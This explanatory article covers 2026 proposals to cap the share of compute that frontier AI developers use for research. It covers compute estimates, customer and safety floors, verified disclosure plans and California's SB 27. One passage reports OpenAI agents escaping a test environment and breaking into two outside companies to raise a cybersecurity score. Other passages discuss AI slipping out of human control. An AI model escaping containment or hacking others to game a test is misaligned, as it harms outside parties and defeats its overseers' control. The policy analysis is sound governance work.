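# Limits on the share of computing power that frontier AI developers may use for research and training

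## How frontier AI developers divide their computing power

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their computing power, or "compute", comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. In the second half of 2026, some researchers and lawmakers proposed rules that would limit the share of compute a developer may use for research and for training new models. Most of the chips would be left to serve customers with existing models. The aim is to slow the arrival of more capable AI while people keep the products they have.

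### What a fleet of AI chips does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning an input into an output. In training, chips set the weights by running the model on data, calculating how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating the process. Inference means running the model without changing its weights, for instance to answer a question.

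The best-known use of computing power is the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the long search before a final run, in which companies run experiments at various scales to test which ideas work. Companies also train some models that they never release, according to the same paper.

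Companies also need chips to make training data, which mixes training with inference. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and error, the model first attempts many problems, which is inference. Its weights change only after a grader, often another model, has scored the attempts. Developers also run models for their own staff, especially as coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies all such use as internal inference, as opposed to external inference, which serves customers through apps and programming interfaces.

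Developers use some compute for safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how to make them behave as intended, and running classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse. Some chips are unused. Dean and Larsen count three kinds of machines as idle: spares that a company keeps ready, machines that are down, and new racks that are not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen sort these jobs by purpose. They define capabilities research to include experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that helps with these. This category is much broader than training, and the line between it and safety work is hard to draw.

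The same chip can usually do any of these jobs. Its task depends on the software and model that engineers load onto it, so a developer can move chips from experiments to serving customers, or the reverse. Developers can also rent chips to competitors. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with compute equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips on a fast common network, so scattered chips that can serve customers may be useless for such a run. A developer may also have no say over chips that a cloud company operates. Still, for the most part, managers choose the split between research and customers and can change it.

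### How much compute the leading developers have

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second and divide it by the same figure for the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

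That unit measures the size of a fleet, while chip-hours and operations measure the work done. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and lawmakers often single out the largest models with a threshold of 1e25 FLOP of training, or ten trillion trillion operations. A single H100 running at its rated 8-bit peak would need about 160 years to perform that many. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took one to five times this amount.

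The fullest public estimates of each developer's computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). They cover all the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
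| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about six million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation worldwide at the time, so these five companies probably had less than half of the total. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or the recommendation systems that choose advertisements and posts. The developers' part has been growing quickly. OpenAI's fleet, for example, roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

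OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures to a number of chips. Epoch AI takes the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year and shifts it by a few months to allow for installation. It then divides OpenAI's added power among the chip types, using the power that each type draws in a server, and converts the result to H100-equivalents. Because several of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The range in the table covers the middle 90% of the results.

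A second estimate divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices. The result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (506,000 against 384,000), though their ranges overlap.

The estimates for the other companies are less certain. Anthropic's rests mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an investor memo written by OpenAI, its main competitor. That would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth that came late in the year, but does not settle on one. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their compute goes to their frontier AI divisions. Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "vibe-sy". It estimates that DeepMind used about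 half of Google's AI compute and considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

Part of the difficulty is that the compute a developer uses differs from the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, often on long contracts. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which need many of the same chips for advertising and, in Google's case, for outside cloud customers, including Anthropic.

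Cloud partners also run compute on developers' behalf. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer similar services with Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays for that compute, so Epoch AI includes it, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total for 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used, and Epoch AI leaves it out, although it may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Whether such compute is counted matters for a rule about shares. If half of OpenAI's own fleet does research, adding Microsoft's servers at that upper estimate would lower the research share from 50% to 40%, with no change in how any chip is used.

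### How they split it

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and most of the available figures are for spending. The most detailed are for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, the company spent $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts and assigned $1 billion to 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. By that estimate, research and training together took about $5 billion, close to three quarters of the total. The split is approximate because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

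Denain and Wu report that only about $500 million of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They found a similar split at two smaller Chinese developers that published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

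Three companies are a small sample, and spending is an imperfect measure of computation. Chips used for experiments spend more time waiting between runs or recovering from failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Measured in FLOP, final runs would therefore make up a somewhat larger share of the research budget than these percentages suggest. A rule that covered only final training runs would still miss most of what OpenAI spent on improving its models.

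The split has shifted since then. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. Research spending rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion, but spending on inference rose faster. By the end of the year, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents available for research, more than twice its entire fleet a year earlier. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released in 2025, nevertheless took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although its whole development, including experiments, probably took more.

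Anthropic devoted a larger share to research and training. Based on press reports of the company's projections, Epoch AI estimates spending of about $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

For 2026, only totals are available. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, triple the figure for 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion over the same period. Revenue therefore grew about fourteenfold while compute and infrastructure expense grew less than fourfold. This is weak evidence that Anthropic, too, now uses a larger share of its chips to serve customers, unless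 its profit on each request has risen very steeply. None of these figures, for any company or year, separates safety research from capabilities research.

### Why researchers began to ask for limits

AI systems now do a growing part of AI research. Agents write code and start their own experiments, and the record-keeping scheme that Dean and Larsen propose for developers has an entry for the agent, if any, that launched each research job. Many researchers worry that each better model will speed up the research that produces the next, and that progress may become too fast for people to find and repair faults in one generation of systems before the next arrives. Both the agents and their experiments run on chips, so the speed of this loop depends partly on how much compute a company gives to research.

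On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of fast development, said the breach had forced the company to pause training models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

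A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures that day, and the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

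The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is created. The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown or a rule on how companies divide their compute. OpenAI backed it as a company, in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it.

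Specific proposals followed within days. In early August, *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively suggested minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. By December, a California bill, SB 27, included a maximum share for research.

These proposals contain three kinds of share rule. A research cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research. In SB 27, as summarised in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), capabilities research includes training, experiments and running AI agents. A customer floor sets a minimum share for external inference, for example 70%. A safety floor sets a minimum share for safety research, for example 25%.

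## The case for capping the research share

The most detailed case for a research cap comes from people who think advanced AI could escape human control and want more time to prevent it. AI Futures Project published its version in August 2026, after about a week of brainstorming. It mainly suggests that a frontier developer use at least about 70% of its compute for external customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave about 5% for capabilities research, or 50,000 H100-equivalents in a fleet of one million. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research of all kinds in 2025, so the cut would be large.

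### Floors for customers and for safety

AI Futures Project sees two good uses for the chips that a cap would take away from research. They can earn revenue by running existing models, or they can help researchers study and manage the risks of those models. Some safety work needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or to better monitor AI systems in operation. Requiring a company to devote a large enough share of its compute to either use alone would slow it down. The group combined the two because revenue from customers makes the rule affordable and safety research makes better use of the delay.

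The two floors reserve 95% of a company's compute for customers and safety, which leaves little room for idle chips. Some chips are always idle, and at the 7% Dean and Larsen use in an example, a company could never meet both floors. A workable version would have to measure shares of the compute in use.

The customer floor also has a loophole. A developer could sell model access to an outside firm, let that firm generate and grade training data, and then buy the data. The computing power would count as customer use even though it was used for the developer's research. Training on saved customer conversations would have a similar effect. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on any data they retain from external use.

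With the customer floor at 100%, the rule becomes a pause. No chip may train a model or run an experiment, and any chip without customers to serve must stand idle. The company can keep selling its existing models but cannot make better ones. It could still prepare, for instance by generating a large stock of training data before the rule takes effect, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Safety experiments would also stop unless the rule exempted them. AI Futures Project regards a full pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

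The group was confident that strict limits should apply from about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. In August they disagreed about whether strict limits should begin at once, though all of them wanted to start moderate trials. By November one of them, Eli Lifland, was writing in the opening sentence of *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that companies should begin pacing "as soon as possible".

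### Publishing the safety work

A minimum share of compute for safety research is easy to abuse if the company decides what counts as safety. A regulator knows much less than the company about any given experiment, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. Companies could also donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits.

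Requiring companies to publish the work they do with compute set aside for safety research reduces what they gain by cheating. If a company's researchers use that compute to find a better training method, the company pays for all of it and every competitor gets the method for free. An auditor then has the fairly simple job of checking that the work has been published, and doesn't need to judge what the researchers intended.

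Good safety experiments often need a company's real production code, which the company will not want competitors to see. If the rule were very strict, researchers might study less realistic systems. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an auditor for further redactions in particular cases. The auditor would see the full records and would have to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

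Because nobody has tried this, the floor would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if a company in effect spends all of it on capabilities. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety results and little else, the government would raise the floor to about 25%. The group still expects some of the safety spending to advance capabilities. When it modelled the full proposal, it assumed that the 25% for safety would help capabilities as much as an additional 5% of compute spent on them directly, doubling the effective research share from 5% to 10%.

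One weakness of publication, which the incentive argument omits, is that a published advance speeds up the whole field, including developers in countries without the rule. The arrangement therefore depends on companies choosing not to do research that produces such advances once they cannot keep the results to themselves. The group calls a second approach competitive with its own, in which auditors would confirm that the work was safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by using its findings in frontier models, and adjust the floor accordingly. This would keep more findings secret, but it would bring back the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

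The idea of reserving a share of resources for safety research is older than the pacing debate. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites this pledge and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as total compute grows, and the company's power capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

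### Who gives up the chips

Developers can only get more compute for safety by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist, compared these two options in a mathematical model based on an example by AI Futures Project. In the model, 50% of compute initially goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts.

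Taking the chips from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking them from capabilities research delays each capability and gives safety researchers longer to prepare for it. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will release when development is complete. Gan measures both delays in lost customer services. Which source of chips leads to the smaller loss depends on how many of the released chips customers can eventually use. It also depends on how much compute research has to begin with, because a company that uses most of its compute for research loses less time for each chip taken from research. Above a research share of about 64%, taking chips from research leads to the smaller loss even if customers could use every chip it releases.

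At least one company may be above that line. Gan cites 2026 accounts of a frontier developer in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The comparison is rough because that figure includes safety work and other internal use as well as capabilities research. Still, for companies like this, the model supports taking chips from research.

Another of its results is less helpful to supporters of a cap. Gan assumed a modest limit on customers' losses, equal to 11.5% of their services over the 18 months. Within that limit, taking compute for safety research early and only from customers lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best policy tested that also cut research did less than one percentage point better. In that setting, nearly all the benefit came from doing more safety research and hardly any from slowing capabilities. AI Futures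 Project chose the 75% starting figure as an example, so the results are useful for comparing policies but of little use for estimating the actual danger. In the model, cuts to research matter more when the limit on customers' losses is higher or when research has a larger share of compute.

Gan also found that safety compute should be highest relative to customer compute near the beginning, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. A floor that starts at 5% and rises is instead lowest at the beginning. The two are compatible if the trial period ends before AI starts to automate its own development, which is a reason to begin trials early. AI Futures Project recommends starting trials immediately, with a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

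### Disclosure first, reallocation second

In November 2026, members of the same group put disclosure ahead of any limit, proposing a "verified compute allocation disclosure", or VCAD, a regular report of how a developer used its compute, checked by an independent auditor. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such a report, because companies can evade nearly any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to rules that do not mention compute. For instance, if a company had to wait several months before using a new model for its own research, an auditor would need to know that the model was not already running on an unreported cluster.

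Dean and Larsen published a fuller plan a week later. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they helped capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also give an estimated error rate and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. Companies could begin voluntarily. Competitors and the public could then believe a company that said it was slowing down, and lawmakers could later adopt a process companies had already tested.

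The step after disclosure is reallocation, in which companies move compute out of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen illustrate this step with two sample reports whose figures are percentages. The table applies those percentages to a fleet of one million H100-equivalents, a little smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

| Use | Before (H100-equivalents) | After (H100-equivalents) | Change |
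|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 190,000 | −450,000 |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 20,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Other service to customers | 190,000 | 510,000 | +320,000 |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 | +70,000 |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 40,000 | 110,000 | +70,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 |

The capabilities total, which includes customer traffic that feeds training, falls from 660,000 chips to 200,000, or from 66% of the fleet to 20%. About 70% of the reassigned chips go to serving customers, which raises that use from 19% of the fleet to 51%. Safety-related work also grows, but in this example it stays well below the August proposal's 25% floor.

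Dean and Larsen label these percentages as examples, but their starting point is plausible. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. An estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, even though revenue was growing rapidly.

The November plan is milder than the August one because it leaves about 20% for capabilities, while the August floors would leave 5%. Dean and Larsen would also have people and AI systems classify each job, whereas the August plan's reliance on publication was meant to spare auditors from judging what research was for. To make this classification safer, they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

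It would be simpler still to count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, considered such a definition and found that it would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but they leave out some safety work and service to customers. Companies can then use their remaining compute to make AI safer and to give outsiders access to their models. If a company kept its best models to itself, the public would know less about what AI can do and a few people inside the company would have more power. Supporters of a cap who worry about concentrated power therefore have a further reason to exempt service to customers.

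Dean and Larsen estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use it to arrange something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

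### A ceiling on the total amount

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, arrived at a limit on research compute for different reasons. Calero is not sure that slowing AI is or ever will be desirable, but asks how best to do it if it were. His answer depends on what he calls a critical window, a range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones. A month of delay in that window is worth much more than a month before it, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind and have AI good enough to help them.

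This is why Calero objects to a six-month pause. If the pause ends before the window begins, everything happens later and researchers get no extra time during the window, when they need it. They may even get less, because chips and algorithms continue to improve during the pause, so companies can advance faster than usual when it ends. This accumulated potential is known as an overhang. A better restriction would last through the whole window, and governments could tighten or loosen it as they learned more.

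His proposal has several layers:

- a hard cap on the total compute that each company may use for research and development in a year
- a tax on research compute that rises as a company approaches the cap
- a separate cap on the size of any single training run
- a higher research cap for companies with an approved safety case, meaning a documented argument that they can manage faster progress safely

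The hard cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as the loss of control over an AI system. The tax is for harms that grow more gradually and that society can adapt to. It would apply only above a certain amount of compute, to spare small companies. The limit on single runs stops a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one enormous model. It also guards against cheating, because a huge training run would be harder to disguise as customer service than many small experiments would.

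Calero wants the cap to cover all research because final training runs use only a small part of research compute and the rest produces most new algorithms. Lifland similarly argues that if rules only delayed training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods that they could not yet use at full scale. Other countries could steal these methods before the government approved a run, and progress could come in a sudden burst once it did.

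An absolute yearly cap on research compute constrains the largest companies first and lets others catch up, which Calero concedes is worse for some kinds of risk. A cap on the share leaves the largest company with the largest research programme. Suppose the absolute cap were 200,000 H100-equivalents running all year. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI could then use about 11% of its fleet for research, and the much smaller SpaceXAI about a third. With a 20% cap on the share instead, OpenAI would have about 349,000 H100-equivalents for research and SpaceXAI 123,000.

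The difference widens as fleets grow because, as Gan points out, a constant share of a growing fleet is a growing amount of compute. OpenAI's fleet has recently doubled about every six months. If the fleet in Dean and Larsen's example did the same, the 20% allotted to capabilities research would grow from 200,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents in a little over ten months. The company would then have as much compute for that research as before the cap, though still far less than it would have had without one. An absolute cap would hold this compute at 200,000 H100-equivalents, which after a year would be 5% of the fleet. Calero would let the cap rise over time, at a rate the authorities could change.

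A company could evade either kind of limit, but in different ways. Under an absolute cap, it could split itself in two and claim two allowances, so Calero says regulators would have to count related companies as one. Splitting gains nothing under a share rule if every part has to meet it, but a company can enlarge its research allowance by adding customer chips. With a 20% cap, every four chips it rents to serve customers allow it one more for research.

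### Why supporters favour a share

The main practical advantage of a cap is that companies can keep earning money. A ban on new data centres would hit customers as hard as researchers, and Calero rejects it for that reason. In Dean and Larsen's example, by contrast, the compute serving customers grows to more than two and a half times its former size. It is less certain that the company could sell that much. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but it also warns that it could end up with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs. A cap also slows research less over time, because companies use their revenue to buy more chips.

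Supporters also think that compute is the right thing to limit. Researchers, human or artificial, come up with ideas, but they need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI had caused 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that METR's figure credits AI with progress that came from those chips. When the extra compute is counted separately, AI's contribution falls below half. If that is correct, a limit on research compute would restrain much of the acceleration even while AI agents did more of the work. The size of the correction depends on how much compute Anthropic added.

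The cap would also be a number, the same for every company. AI Futures Project contrasts this with the system it prefers in the long run, in which outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates. That system depends on judgement, so an official with a grudge could pressure the assessors to rate one company as more dangerous than its rivals. A compute limit would make it much harder to single out a company. A company might still bribe officials to ignore forbidden research, but investigators could catch that more easily because it would be clear whether the company had kept to its allocation.

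This is persuasive about the percentage itself, but most of the discretion would lie in deciding which jobs count towards it. An official who wanted to punish a company could classify its borderline projects as capabilities research while exempting a competitor's. Publishing the safety work would help, since outsiders could compare the decisions. A uniform cap would also affect companies unequally. Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute to research than OpenAI did in 2025, so a 20% cap would have cut a somewhat larger part of Anthropic's research.

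The last argument for a cap is that it could be introduced quickly. AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require pacing "today with essentially no further preparation". It considers a temporary pause, the first of its options, simple enough for the government to enforce in several ways. If penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough at first to check compliance with a customer floor. That is plausible for a simple floor but less so for the safety share, which the group itself says needs a trial period.

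A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objected that federal agencies have only the powers that existing laws give them, and that no law explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which could take longer than the group's forecasts allow. The group acknowledged that some of its proposals might need Congress, but thought that state action or agreements between companies might be enough. Lifland and colleagues in the group now support a state bill, California's SB 27, and advised one of its co-sponsors.

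### Most of the time comes early

The main weakness of a constant share, which AI Futures Project acknowledges in its own proposal, is that most of the extra time would come at relatively low levels of capability. The group calls this "the opposite of what we want" because it cares most about the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with safety research.

Suppose a cap halves the speed of research throughout. An early stage that would have taken twelve months now takes twenty-four. A later stage, in which AI does most of the research and progress is much faster, might have taken one month and now takes two. Society gains an extra year with the weaker systems but only an extra month with the stronger ones. If the computing fleet keeps growing, the later gain may be even smaller.

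Extra time early on still has some value. AI Futures Project notes that if companies cannot protect their models from theft, it may be better to spend longer at lower capability levels, where competitors have less to steal. Governments and auditors would also have longer to learn how to run the system of limits.

The group also recommends that the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the floors as the models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a weaker rule of this type. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives models a single score for general capability, and the strongest public model scored 169 at the time of a major AI-assisted theft earlier in 2026. Companies would commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reached 205, and larger shares after that. This is plainly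 insufficient but achievable, according to ptd, who hopes it would set a precedent. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, which is a weak basis for a rule about AI research.

Another remedy is to add a limit that works better later on. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compared a research cap with a waiting period before companies may use new models for their own research. They judged the cap about as good or slightly better, because it slows companies immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period build up over time. Political feasibility aside, they would use both.

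## The California bill that would set a cap: SB 27

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's 2027–28 legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would impose a research cap and a waiting period on the largest AI developers and make them report every month how they use their compute. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced the bill with Becker and is one of its sponsors. The bill aims to ensure that "AI safety keeps pace with innovation", according to *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* on Becker's website.

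The introduced text does not yet give figures for the research cap, the length of the waiting period, or the percentage of revenue that a court could take as a fine, though its dates are more definite.

| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Research cap and waiting period |
| July 2027 | Wider powers for the California Office of Emergency Services |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the monthly reports |

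### Which companies it covers

The limits would apply only to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, say a company counts as one if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past twelve months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP.

The second condition excludes almost no frontier developers. At their rated 8-bit peak, 100,000 H100s would perform 1e25 operations in about 14 hours. The final run for GPT-4.5 used tens of thousands of these chips for months.

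The spending condition excludes more developers. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A reasonable guess is that he meant the five American developers with the most compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $4.1 billion, so both are well over the $1 billion threshold. For the other three, OpenAI's cloud bill gives a rough price for compute. OpenAI paid $16.3 billion in 2025 for a fleet that grew to about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, so $1 billion bought at most about 100,000 of them for a year. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had six times that many at the end of 2025, so it would pass $1 billion by using about a sixth of them for research, even before paying its staff.

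Lifland and colleagues still worry that the bill may cover too few companies, because only research spending on models above 1e25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. How easily a company could avoid the bill by reclassifying its spending depends on how officials treat small experiments. If an experiment counts whenever it helps to prepare a large model, OpenAI would have had to reclassify about seven eighths of its 2025 research spending, which is hardly plausible. Avoiding the bill is much easier if only work on the large models themselves counts, because the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million in 2024.

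### The research cap

Starting in April 2027, SB 27 would bar a covered company from using more than a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues list training, experiments and running AI agents among the activities that count toward the cap.

SB 27's cap would probably cover experiments designed and run by people, although press accounts describe a narrower rule. Focal News reports a cap on compute for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors, and *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, by White, uses similar words. The broader description comes from Lifland and colleagues, who go through the bill's definitions in detail and have advised the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsors it. It also fits the bill's purpose better, because a company could avoid the narrower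 cap by keeping its human researchers' names on experiments that its agents had largely designed.

How strict the cap would be depends on the percentage, which lawmakers have not yet chosen. A 50% cap would have changed almost nothing at OpenAI in 2025, when research took about half of its compute. The 15% cap that Dean and Larsen considered would have cut research compute by about 70% at OpenAI and 75% at Anthropic, or somewhat less if some of the companies' safety research fell outside the cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the final percentage will be too high. They also object that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power.

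### The waiting period

The second limit restricts how a company may use a new "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. For a set time after last changing the model's weights, the company may only train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate its own frontier research, or use anything the model generates to materially improve its model designs or training methods.

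The waiting period starts at the last change to the weights, so further training restarts it. If the wait were three months and a company finished a model on 1 May, its researchers could begin using it on 1 August. If the company trained the model a little more in mid-July, its researchers could not use the new version until mid-October. Customers could use either version immediately, and some of them might also be doing AI research.

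The rule on generated material addresses a problem with testing how well a model does AI research: a company has to give the model research problems, and the model may solve some of them. Under the bill, the company could run this test but could not then use a valuable solution. This would be difficult to enforce, because an engineer who has read a good idea cannot easily forget it. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but somewhat vague, and suggest that it may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

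Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the exemption for smaller models. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computation, so a model trained today with slightly less than 1e25 FLOP can outperform an older one trained with much more. They think this progress is probably already fast enough to make a waiting period of several months ineffective. A company could run its agents on a new model just below the threshold, which would be better than any larger model that had completed the waiting period.

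Such models would be easy to replace, too. Even though real training runs are several times slower than the chips' rated peak, a developer with 100,000 spare H100s could finish a model of this size every few days. The exemption might also weaken the research cap if companies could leave work on smaller models out of their totals. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would not burden small companies, since both limits apply only to very large developers.

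### Monthly reports without an auditor

Each covered company would also publish a monthly "frontier visibility report". According to Lifland and colleagues, it would describe the capabilities of the company's frontier models and how the company had allocated its compute. It would also include employee surveys on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release, lists three categories for the compute figures: reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

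These reports resemble the verified disclosures that Lifland proposed in November, but nobody would have to verify them until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. White and Focal News both mention independent evaluators who would check the reports. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit companies before that date. Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still undecided, according to Focal News.

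Dean and Larsen recommended establishing trustworthy disclosure before reallocating computing power, but SB 27 would impose the limit first. For the first year and a half, a company's own figures would be the main evidence of whether it had complied. If OpenAI's fleet kept doubling every six months, it would be eight times larger by the time the bill required an independent evaluation.

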